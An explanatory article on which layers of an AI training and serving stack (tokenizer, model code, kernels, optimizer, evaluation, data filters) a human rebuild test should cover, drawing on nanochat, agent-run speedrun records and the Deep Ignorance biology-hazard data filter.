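# Choosing which layers of an AI training and serving stack a human rebuild test should cover

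## What a rebuild test is, and the layers of an AI stack

A rebuild test is an exercise in which engineers reconstruct a working part of an AI system without AI help or access to the existing code. The part might be the program that cleans training text, or the one that spreads a model's arithmetic over thousands of chips. The engineers work from a written specification of what the part must do and a set of checks it must pass. The test shows the organisation, before an emergency, whether it still employs people who understand the part well enough to repair or replace it.

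The stack is all the software between raw data and a model that answers users. It gathers and filters text, trains the model, evaluates it and serves it to the public. Until recently people wrote nearly all of this software by hand, so nobody had much reason to ask whether they still could.

### How much of the code AI systems now write

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. The newest figure, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, is that Claude made more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

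Google's latest figure for its share of AI-generated code seems to be from April, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI generated 75% of all new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. In a later interview, covered in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, he said the percentage no longer means much because AI is involved in almost every line. He said instead that in the four weeks after Google launched its coding agent, Argon, engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse about a third fewer.

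Both companies report these figures about themselves, and both sell the tools in question. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define "contribution", so the word could mean a line, a single edit or a bundle of edits. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has vouched for the filing's accuracy.

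The May figure is more reliable because Anthropic explained its method, which counts lines merged to production that its systems can trace to Claude. The tracing is incomplete, and the untraced lines include machine-generated files that no person typed either, so 80% is probably too low. Google uses a different measure, counting new code that an engineer has approved. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, warns that companies' figures are not always comparable. They show the direction of change but are too imprecise to rank laboratories.

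None of this proves that anyone has lost a skill. A share of code shows only who typed it, and an engineer who directs and reviews the work may understand it well. But Anthropic quotes two anonymous employees whose remarks hint at a loss. One had not written any code for about five months. The other described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Two remarks are thin evidence, but a rebuild test, unlike a percentage of code, can settle whether engineers still have the skill.

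A second reason to run a rebuild test is that it gives engineers an independent, human-written version to compare with the existing one. Anthropic warns investors that its models could copy flaws into later models, and that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Besides writing code, Claude generates and processes training data and automates evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard's account of the filing, so it is used at both ends of the stack. The comparison won't reveal mistakes in the specification, because both versions follow it.

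### Why somebody has to choose the scope

One person can write a small stack by hand, as the open-source project nanochat shows, but not a frontier laboratory's stack. Business Standard reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that figure is accurate, an engineer produced in one day what would have taken nine working weeks in 2024.

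That figure should be read with some caution. For the second quarter, Anthropic put the typical engineer's multiple at 8 and said that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Either output rose more than fivefold within a quarter or the two figures count different things. But the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were much lower, because Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there, and people who cannot read all the code in time will certainly not rewrite it.

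Somebody has to choose which layers the test covers, and there is no known published human rebuild test of a whole AI stack to use as a model, though a company may well have run one privately. The criteria below are therefore inferences from related cases: small stacks that people or AI agents wrote, faults that laboratories found in their own systems, and the rules other industries apply to software they did not write themselves.

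### One sentence on its way through the stack

Suppose a harbour town's website includes the sentence "The ferry leaves at nine." A crawler downloads the page. The data pipeline strips out the menus, removes near-copies of pages it already has, and filters for language, quality and sometimes dangerous subjects. It then mixes the remaining text with books, code and other text. People can read only a tiny part of that mixture, so if a filter drops the wrong documents, they may not notice until the model behaves oddly months later.

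Next the tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. Many tokenizers learn their pieces by starting from single bytes and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighbouring pair, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word is split into several. The ferry sentence might become six tokens, one for each of its five words and one for the full stop.

From here on the sentence consists of tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions: a list has one, a table has two. The model code looks up a list of, say, 4,096 numbers for each token, which turns six tokens into a tensor of shape 6 × 4,096. It sends this tensor through a long series of blocks, which combine it with the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At the end come probabilities for the next token at every position. Training compares them with the text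 that really followed, through a quantity called the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens the model has to predict, and p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the correct token after "The ferry leaves at" is "nine" and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, that position adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. A probability of 0.2 would add only about 1.6.

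The gradient shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss. For every weight w, it contains ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L changes as w changes. The model code computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every block. An engineer can check any entry without relying on that backward calculation. She computes the loss with the weight raised by a small amount h and again with it lowered by h, then compares (L(w+h) − L(w−h)) / (2h) with the code's result.

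The arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tensors. Kernels are hard to judge because the order of additions affects the answer. For example, one common 16-bit number format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Good kernels keep their running totals in a longer format, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

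Engineers deal with this by running a differential test, in which they give two implementations the same input and compare the outputs. One of the two is usually a reference implementation, a slow and simple version whose output they take as correct. Rounding can make correct outputs differ slightly, so engineers have to allow a tolerance, and an error smaller than that tolerance can go undetected.

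A large model does not fit on one GPU, and one GPU would take far too long even if it did. Parallelism code gives each GPU a share of the text, the weights or the blocks. The GPUs then exchange results through collective operations, in which many of them combine or share data. Suppose one GPU computes a gradient of 0.4 for some weight from its share of the text, and another computes 0.2. A collective sum gives both GPUs 0.6, and each divides by two to get the average, 0.3. If the code leaves out the division, nothing crashes, but the gradient is twice as large as it should be.

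Now the optimizer changes the weights. Its simplest rule is w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight as well. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it works like this:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε prevents division by zero. If one of these constants is wrong, the loss often still falls, but not as far as it could have.

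The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a set of files with the weights and everything else it needs to resume after a failure: the optimizer's averages, the place in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. If a program restores the weights but not the averages, it will still resume training, and the logs will look normal.

After this first phase, engineers train the model further on how to behave, including which requests to refuse. This safety training mostly uses the same layers with different data, so a fault in the tokenizer or the optimizer can affect it too.

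An evaluation harness then gives the model its tasks, runs it and scores the results. If a task asks when a ferry leaves and the model correctly answers "9 a.m.", a harness that looks for the exact word "nine" will mark the answer wrong. In a safety test where the harness searches for the words of a refusal, a similar mistake could make a dangerous model look safe or a safe model look dangerous.

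Finally, the inference engine runs the trained model. When a visitor types a question, the engine turns it into tokens and runs the model to get probabilities for the next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer, "At nine," is complete. To save time, the engine handles many users together and stores intermediate results, so its code usually differs from the training code, although the weights are the same.

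That makes nine layers. A layer here is a part of the stack with a stated input, a stated output and a check for correctness.

| Layer | Input | Output | Acceptance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Raw documents and a written filter policy | Clean documents in chosen proportions | On a sample that people have labelled, it keeps and drops the right documents |
| Tokenizer | Text | Token numbers | Decoding returns the exact text; the numbers match the reference |
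| Model code | Token numbers and weights | Probabilities, loss and gradients | Outputs match a reference implementation within tolerance; gradients pass the small-change check |
| Kernels | Tensors | The result of one operation | Differential test against a slow version, over many tensor shapes and number formats |
| Parallelism | A model and a batch of text to divide among GPUs | The same loss and gradients that one GPU would give | A small model trains alike on one GPU and on many |
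| Optimizer | Weights, gradients and settings | New weights | Several steps match values from a reference |
| Checkpointing | The state of a training run | Saved files and a restored run | A stopped and resumed run follows an uninterrupted one |
| Evaluation harness | A model, tasks and scoring rules | Scores | It agrees with human marks on stored answers; a known model gets its known score |
| Inference engine | Weights and users' requests | Answers | Token probabilities match the model code, for one request and for a full batch |

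Some layers can be checked much more exactly than others. Every number in a tokenizer's output can be marked right or wrong, while checking a data pipeline depends on people agreeing about which documents belong in it.

Software from the chip makers sits beneath all nine layers. On Nvidia's GPUs, this includes CUDA, the platform on which kernels run, and NCCL, the library that performs collective operations. Some vendor software is closed and some is open. The vendor boundary is the interface where a team decides to stop rebuilding and accept the supplier's software below it as given.

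### Three questions to ask of each layer

One consideration is how much harm a silent fault would do. A silent fault is an error that raises no alarm and lets training or serving continue with worse or different results. Loud faults are less of a worry because engineers know they have to fix them. For example, Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which traced it to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days. A rebuild test could reasonably check whether its engineers could still do it alone.

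A silent fault gives nobody a reason to start looking for it. The silent faults that matter most affect safety training, safety evaluation or the deployed model's behaviour, because they can change what the model does to people or hide it from the people responsible for noticing. A fault that wastes a tenth of the computing budget is expensive but matters less.

Review will not catch every bug. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, it estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have stopped roughly a third of the underlying bugs before release. The company's existing process had missed all of these bugs.

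A layer's rate of change can be a reason for or against testing it. If a layer stays the same for years, a single rebuild remains informative for a long time, and the engineers can take their time writing a good specification. If it changes every month, the result is soon out of date, but people's knowledge also goes stale sooner and new faults keep appearing, which is a reason to test it more often. The solution may be to rebuild the part that changes slowly. For example, the mathematics of attention, the operation through which a model relates tokens to one another, changes much more slowly than the kernels that compute it on each new generation of GPU.

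For a layer to suit a rebuild test, people must be able to replace it with their own version and check that version objectively, separately from the rest of the stack. The optimizer is easy to check because it takes numbers and returns numbers, and someone can write a reference version in an afternoon. Parallelism code is harder because some errors only appear with many GPUs, which are expensive. If the only check is to train a whole model and see how it turns out, people learn very little from a failed rebuild, because many things could have caused the failure.

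The answers can conflict. A mistake in the data pipeline can do great harm and is among the hardest to judge. A tokenizer is easy to check, but a laboratory learns little from a pass about whether its people could repair the rest of the stack.

### Three treatments

A scope assigns each layer one of three treatments. One is rebuilding, in which people reconstruct the layer from the specification and run their version against the acceptance check. Rebuilding takes the most effort of the three and is the only one that directly shows whether people can still do the work.

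In a boundary check, people write and run tests at the layer's interface without examining its internals. For a collective sum, they might place a known number on each of eight GPUs, call the vendor's library, and confirm that every GPU receives the right total. They would repeat this with awkward sizes and with numbers that round badly. Writing such tests without AI help takes a real understanding of what the layer should do, but writing them does not show that anyone could replace the layer if the supplier withdrew it. The tests can also only find faults that some input exposes.

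Leaving a layer out of the test means accepting it as it is. That can be sensible if a fault would be obvious, or if thousands of other users would probably run into it first. It makes less sense for code that only one laboratory runs, because no one outside the laboratory will find the bugs.

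## nanochat: a full stack written by one person

On 13 October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, published *nanochat*, a small version of the whole stack. It covers the steps from training text to a chat page in 8,304 lines of code across 44 files. Most of the code is Python that runs on PyTorch, an open-source library for tensor arithmetic. A small part, the tokenizer training, is in Rust, a faster language. The standard run took 3 hours and 51 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and cost about $92, at a rental rate of about $24 an hour for all eight.

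The result is a weak model with 561 million weights. When Willison (2025, *nanochat*) asked a copy of it about dogs, it introduced itself as a veterinary doctor. Karpathy likened talking to it to talking to a kindergartener. But a patient reader can trace a sentence through the code for the whole stack, and nanochat is probably the closest public equivalent to a human rebuild of one.

Tangermann's *Inventor of Vibe Coding Admits He Hand-Coded His New Project* reports that Karpathy called the code "basically entirely hand-written" and said he had tried AI agents a few times but found them "net unhelpful". He later explained that he had used autocomplete, typing the first letters of a piece of code and then accepting or correcting a model's suggestion for the rest. The agents struggled because his code was unusual. For example, he had written his own routine for sharing gradients between GPUs,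 and the agents kept trying to replace it with PyTorch's standard tool.

He made an exception for the Rust code. He was new to Rust, so he let a model write some of it. He felt safe doing so because he had tests and a human-written Python reference implementation that he fully understood.

Karpathy wrote nanochat in a bit more than a month, but a rebuild test would probably take longer. He used AI autocomplete, he is an unusually experienced engineer, and he borrowed ideas and some code from modded-nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. He could also change the design whenever it became awkward, while engineers in a rebuild test have to meet a specification.

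### Which files belong to which layer

The file list in the spring 2026 version of *nanochat* fits the nine layers fairly well, though parallelism has no file of its own.

| Layer | Main files | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | dataset.py, dataloader.py | Text that other teams had already collected and filtered |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.py, and the Rust trainer | tiktoken, OpenAI's library, turns text into tokens |
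| Model code | gpt.py | PyTorch works out the gradients |
| Kernels | fp8.py, which prepares tensors for 8-bit arithmetic | Flash Attention 3 and the kernels in PyTorch and CUDA |
| Parallelism | Parts of optim.py and dataloader.py | PyTorch and NCCL move the data between GPUs |
| Optimizer | optim.py | Ideas from modded-nanoGPT |
| Checkpointing | checkpoint_manager.py | PyTorch's file format |
| Evaluation harness | core_eval.py, loss_eval.py, the tasks folder | Public question sets |
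| Inference engine | engine.py, execution.py, chat_web.py | PyTorch |

Some of these parts are very short. An early copy of tokenizer.py has 396 lines. Wang (2026) counted about 150 lines in the 8-bit code and about 2,000 in torchao, the PyTorch library that does the same job. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy estimated that it takes about 1,000 lines of code to train a model better than GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019.

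The code is this short because it relies on a lot of other people's work. The file that lists the exact versions of its outside packages was 2,004 lines long in October 2025, a quarter of the length of nanochat itself. *nanochat training report* (ffcai, 2025), a user's log from that month, shows nanochat running on PyTorch 2.8.0 and CUDA 12.8. Its developer set out to write everything, but he used PyTorch and wrote no attention kernels or collective operations.

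Nanochat lacks several things that a large laboratory depends on. It runs on one machine with up to eight GPUs, so it has no code for dividing a model among hundreds of machines. It can save and load checkpoints, but it has no code to detect a failed GPU and restart the run, and Karpathy's record runs save no checkpoints along the way. The chat page is for a few visitors. The tasks folder covers science, mathematics, programming, spelling and general knowledge, but it doesn't test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A team that rebuilt nanochat would therefore practise little of the safety work where silent faults matter most.

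Nanochat has one useful built-in check for parallelism. The same program runs on one GPU or eight, and Karpathy says the results are nearly identical, although one GPU takes eight times as long. An engineer who rewrote the gradient-sharing routine could test it by comparing the results of the two runs.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The tokenizer is the easiest layer to mark right or wrong. Nanochat's tokenizer learns its tokens through byte-pair encoding, which joins frequent neighbours, and laerdon (2026) describes the steps. A pattern first cuts the training text into chunks, roughly words, numbers and runs of punctuation. The trainer then starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte value, and joins pairs only inside a chunk.

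Suppose the training text contains only "nine" four times, "line" three times and "pin" twice.

1. The pair i+n occurs 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 times. The next most common, n+e, occurs 7 times. So "in" becomes a token, with the number 256, because the single bytes have taken 0 to 255.
2. The words are now n·in·e, l·in·e and p·in. The pair in+e occurs 4 + 3 = 7 times, more than any other, so "ine" becomes token 257.
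3. Now n+ine occurs 4 times, l+ine 3 times and p+in twice, so "nine" becomes token 258.

To encode new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order. The word "pine" never occurred in the training text, but the merges turn p·i·n·e into p·in·e and then p·ine, which is encoded as 112, 257. Any text can be encoded, because bytes that no merge applies to stay as single bytes.

The October 2025 vocabulary had 65,536 tokens. Nine were special tokens, markers that no merge produces, so the trainer made 65,536 − 256 − 9 = 65,271 merges. In a run recorded in *Nanochat Tokenizer*, the merges took 53 seconds on a sample of about two billion characters.

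One acceptance check is an exact round trip, where decode(encode(x)) = x for every text x, including emoji, Korean, strange spacing and an empty file. This check is necessary, but a wrong tokenizer can pass it. Suppose "line" had also occurred four times. Then n+ine and l+ine would tie for the third merge, and one correct-looking trainer might make "nine" token 258 and "line" token 259, while another did the reverse. Both would pass every round trip, but a model trained with one and served with the other would process "The ferry leaves at nine" as "The ferry leaves at line."

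A rebuild test needs a fixed vocabulary file that contains the merges, the splitting pattern and the special token IDs. The rebuilt encoder must produce exactly the same token IDs as the original on a large, varied text. This comparison also catches an encoder that picks the longest matching token instead of applying the merges in order. If people rebuild the tokenizer trainer too, the specification must include a rule for breaking ties between equally frequent pairs.

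The splitting pattern belongs in the frozen file because a small edit to it can change the tokens a lot. The standard pattern takes digits in groups of up to two, so it cuts 189345 into 18, 93 and 45 before any merging. *nanochat digit-level 32K tokenizer*, a 2026 variant, changes only that rule and turns the same number into six tokens. Karpathy noted in the code that he had never tested whether two digits was a good choice.

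Neither check measures quality. *Tokenizer Thread*, by burtenshaw, reports that nanochat's tokenizer needed 712 tokens for a Korean passage that GPT-4's tokenizer covered in 364, though it did slightly better than GPT-4's on English news. The nanochat tokenizer had learned its merges from mostly English text. All 712 tokens could be correct despite the poor compression, so a laboratory that cares about Korean has to add a compression target to the specification.

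Byte-pair encoding has hardly changed since GPT-2 used a byte-level version in 2019. By 2026 nanochat's default vocabulary had halved to 32,768 tokens, according to Mintlify, and Karpathy had moved the trainer into a separate package, *rustbpe 0.1.0*. The merging procedure is the same, so an engineer who learned it in 2019 could still rebuild it now.

### Where tokenizer faults come from

Most of the trouble is in the code around the algorithm. On 22 October 2025, nine days after nanochat came out, HarleyCooper (2025) reported in *nanochat* that a model they had published was producing gibberish. They had edited the tokenizer's files several times while trying to fix other things, until the files no longer matched the weights, and they could not find the original checkpoints. This is one hobbyist's mistake, and gibberish is easy to notice. But a test of the tokenizer alone could have passed,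 because the fault was a mismatch between the tokenizer's files and the weights. A sensible boundary check would load both together and confirm that a stored sentence still gets its previously recorded loss.

A smaller mismatch would be harder to notice. Nanochat's special tokens mark the start of a document, the beginning and end of each speaker's turn, and the places where the model runs a Python program and receives its output. Their numbers come right after those of the ordinary tokens, from 65,527 to 65,535 in the October version. Adding a new marker at the front of that list would move every other marker up by one. Only conversations would go wrong, because ordinary text would still encode correctly.

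The chat template is the code that puts these markers around the messages. In nanochat it also determines which tokens the model should learn to produce. The assistant's words and its Python programs count towards the loss, while the user's words and the output from Python don't. If an engineer included Python's output by mistake, training would teach the model to make up the results of programs instead of waiting for them. The loss would still fall as usual, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake. To test for this, people can write out the expected tokens for a few conversations by hand, mark each with a 1 if it should count towards the loss or a 0 if it shouldn't, and compare them with the template's output.

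Token handling can also go wrong in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model writes "nine" as two tokens, n and ine, numbered 110 and 257. If the software passes only the text to the training program, that program encodes it again as the single token 258 and adjusts the probability of a token the model never chose. This happens even though encoding text and then decoding it returns the original text. Engineers can avoid the error by passing the original token numbers along with the text, and a rebuild test can check for it with a sequence the encoder would not produce, such as 110, 257.

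The tokenizer can also distort an evaluation. Loss per token is not comparable between vocabularies, because a tokenizer with longer pieces has fewer but harder predictions to make. Nanochat therefore divides the loss by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = Σ(−ln p) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the model gives the single token "nine" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, which works out to 3.9 / (0.693 × 4), or about 1.4 bits per byte. The byte counts come from a table that the tokenizer's training script saves. If the vocabulary changed but the table didn't, a good model would get the wrong score.

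### Model code as a rebuild task

In November 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote a second version of nanochat's model code so that people could use the models with its Transformers library. Hugging Face's *Porting nanochat to Transformers* (2025) describes the details the new code had to match, which are a good draft of what a specification would need.

Some of nanochat's design details are simple. Each block has a step that turns negative numbers into zero and squares positive ones, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9. An engineer who forgot the squaring would still get a model that learns. Nanochat also keeps separate weights for reading tokens and for predicting them, while some other models use one table for both.

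The direction of a rotation is harder to get right. To tell the model where each token stands, the code takes numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a pair (a, b) and an angle φ, nanochat computes

(a cos φ + b sin φ, b cos φ − a sin φ)

while Llama, the Meta model whose code Hugging Face reused, has the two signs the other way round. A model trained from scratch would learn equally well with either, because one is the mirror image of the other. With existing weights, though, the wrong direction gives wrong probabilities. So engineers should test rebuilt model code by loading weights that already exist and comparing its outputs with those of the old code. Training a new model would not expose this error.

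Hugging Face also points out that nanochat rotates its queries and keys, the lists of numbers that attention compares, before normalizing them, which is the reverse of the usual order. The order shouldn't matter here, except for rounding, because normalizing divides a list by its typical size, rotation leaves that size unchanged, and nanochat's normalization has no learned weights that would treat one position in the list differently from another. A grader who compared the code line by line might mark down an engineer who used the usual order, but the engineer's code would pass a differential test with a sensible tolerance.

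Hugging Face assembled most of its version of nanochat from parts of Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and CLIP that were already in its library. That was good engineering, but it would make a poor rebuild test because it mainly requires knowing where the parts are. A fair rule might allow PyTorch and forbid libraries of finished models.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* already provides a format for such tasks, designed for AI agents but also usable with people. Its 19 tasks come from the contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly. In each, the agent receives the previous record-holder's training script and has to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with a hint, which can be anything from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper.

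The final score of a trained model would be a bad way to mark rebuilds, because a correct one could fail by bad luck and a slightly faulty one could pass. Nanochat's target is to beat GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE, an average score over 22 sets of questions. In *Leaderboard* (2026), Karpathy reports that he ran the identical command seven times for one record and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the runs missed the target.

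### What changed in 2026, and who changed it

Since January 2026, nanochat has had a public leaderboard for the time it takes eight H100s to train a model that beats GPT-2. The last row comes from RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the project, and the other rows come from Karpathy's pages.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | First record | |
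| 2 February | 2.91 | 8-bit arithmetic | Model code, kernels |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Twice as much text per step | Optimizer settings |
| 4 March | 2.02 | A different dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix | Data pipeline |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes found by AI agents | Model code, optimizer settings |
| 14 March | 1.65 | More changes found by AI agents | Training code |

The time fell by almost half in 44 days, and more than half of that gain came from the new dataset. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success, and another contributor found this one. No record came from a new tokenizer algorithm, checkpointing code or inference engine.

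The leaderboard is biased evidence of which layers change, however, because it ranks entries only by training speed. Nobody could win by improving the chat page or the checkpoints, and the rules fix the evaluation. Karpathy told contributors that most of their work would probably be in the files for the training script, the model code and the optimizer. The leaderboard is good evidence that those layers change within weeks, but only weak evidence that the others don't. These changes suggest that a rebuild test of the model code should use one dated version as the specification, since the latest version would be out of date before the engineers finished.

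The longer history of the speedrun contest is similar. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, classified the contest's 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 (METR, 2026). Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Early records came mostly from changes to the model's design, later ones from changes to attention and parallelism, and the most recent more often from changes to the optimizer and kernels.

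The 9 and 14 March records on nanochat's leaderboard came from autoresearch, Karpathy's program in which agents edit the training code, train a small model, and check whether the change helped. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports 110 code changes in 12 hours. For the 9 March record, the agents worked on a 12-layer model, and their improvements carried over to the 24-layer model. Karpathy wrote that every improvement in that version came from "fully autonomous" research.

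The agents also found things that people had missed. According to *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), an article in a minor outlet, The Bitcoin Street Journal, about 20 changes remained after two days of tuning, and one of them added a missing multiplier in attention. This multiplier plausibly helps because nanochat's normalization fixes the size of the queries and keys. With 128 numbers in each, the score between two tokens cannot exceed 128/√128, or about 11.3. Without a multiplier, this limit may make it hard to concentrate attention on the few tokens that matter. A rebuild from a specification would have reproduced this weakness.

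METR describes a clearer silent fault in the speedrun contest. The compiled code had been ignoring a setting named window_size, and people overlooked this for months until an agent system called Station discovered it. The runs finished and the results looked reasonable. An engineer who had to rebuild that part by hand and show that each setting changed the output would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

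Karpathy's October 2025 verdict on agents is therefore out of date, at least for improving existing code. Five months later, agents were setting records on the same project. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest limited mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Both agents beat the best human entry, which needed 2,990 training steps. The best agent run needed 2,930, a gain of only 2% for about 14,000 GPU-hours.

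Tuning is easier than writing a stack from nothing, because each attempt gets a score within minutes. METR rated the four speedrun records credited to agents as shallow or moderate in depth, but warned that four cases are too few to distinguish agents from recent human contributors. According to a summary in Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress on a longer task, mostly by adjusting settings. None of these results repeats Karpathy's 2025 attempt to get agents to help write an unusual codebase. But Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so it would be rash to assume that agents would still fail at it.

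Karpathy lets contributors use AI, but since at least the spring of 2026 he has asked them to declare any part of a change that had a substantial AI contribution and that they did not write or do not fully understand.

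## Deep Ignorance: a data filter used as a safety measure

Nanochat downloads text that other teams have already collected and filtered, so engineers who rebuilt it would learn little about the data pipeline. At a large laboratory, the pipeline can include a safety filter that removes text about dangerous subjects before training, so that the model never learns them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind in enough detail for other people to rebuild most of it. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Several leading companies had said they filter dangerous text too, but the team found that none had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it measured success.

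The filter targeted biology that could help someone make a weapon. Deep Ignorance focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, and a few hundred steps of further training were usually enough to undo earlier safeguards.

### A word list and a classifier

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 terms. To make the list, the team used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to pick out specialised terms from 15,231 papers on risky subjects, then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The filter runs a simple text search for the listed terms in every document. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search and needed no further check.

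ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, checks the documents that the search flags. It gives each chunk of a document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This low threshold removes some harmless documents so that the filter misses fewer hazardous ones.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the word list flags. It removed 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a short final phase of training on better text. The weak filter treats pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, even with both the word list and the classifier applied to all the data.

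Deep Ignorance gives two conflicting rules for flagging documents. Under the first, a document is flagged if it contains two or more listed terms, but under the second, in the next sentence, it passes if it does not contain "more than two". An engineer working from the paper alone would have to ask how to treat a document with exactly two terms. The second rule is probably a slip, since other passages repeat "two or more", but a rebuild test would reveal such a slip before anyone had to rely on the specification in an emergency.

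### What the filter did to the models

The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to weapons research. Guessing at random should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. In a harder version, the cloze test, the model does not see the options side by side, and the team checks which answer it rates as most probable.

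| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Word list | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their multiple-choice scores stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for such questions.

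The last column shows that if somebody switched the filter off by accident, the general scores would look normal, and only a test of hazardous knowledge would reveal the mistake. Even that test might miss a partial fault, since the three filtered models got similar scores although their filters removed different amounts of text. A rebuild test should therefore compare the filter's decisions on individual documents instead of relying on the finished model's scores.

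O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the ignorance would last by training the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A laboratory that discovers a filter fault after training can therefore add only weaker safeguards or, for a thorough repair, train the model again.

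Deep Ignorance reports several limits. An attacker who can run 100 steps of training can probably run many thousands, although good training data may be hard to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create. A filtered model can also use hazardous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence tested withstood further training combined with hazardous passages in the prompt. The models were small, handled only text and had no instruction training. Filtering also seems to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack.

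### How much slips through

The number of hazardous documents that a filter misses is

missed = N × r × (1 − R)

where N is the number of documents, r is the share of them that is hazardous, and R is the recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. Suppose there are one million documents and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are hazardous. With a recall of 98%, the filter removes 4,900 and misses 100. If a bug lowers the recall to 95%, it misses 250. At the same rates, a corpus of 410 million documents would contain about 41,000 missed documents before the bug and 102,500 after it.

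The 0.5% is an assumption, but O'Brien and colleagues did measure a recall of 98% for their word list. Its recall on web pages could be lower. They tested it largely on scientific papers and on lectures, exams and articles that a model had rewritten from such papers. They also included web pages, but chose them from pages the word list had already flagged, so the list could hardly miss any.

The team also found that 44% of the test documents the list flagged were hazardous. This figure doesn't apply to the web either, because more than a third of the test set was hazardous. In the example above, a filter that removed 8.42% of the million documents would discard 84,200, of which only 4,900, or about 6%, would be hazardous.

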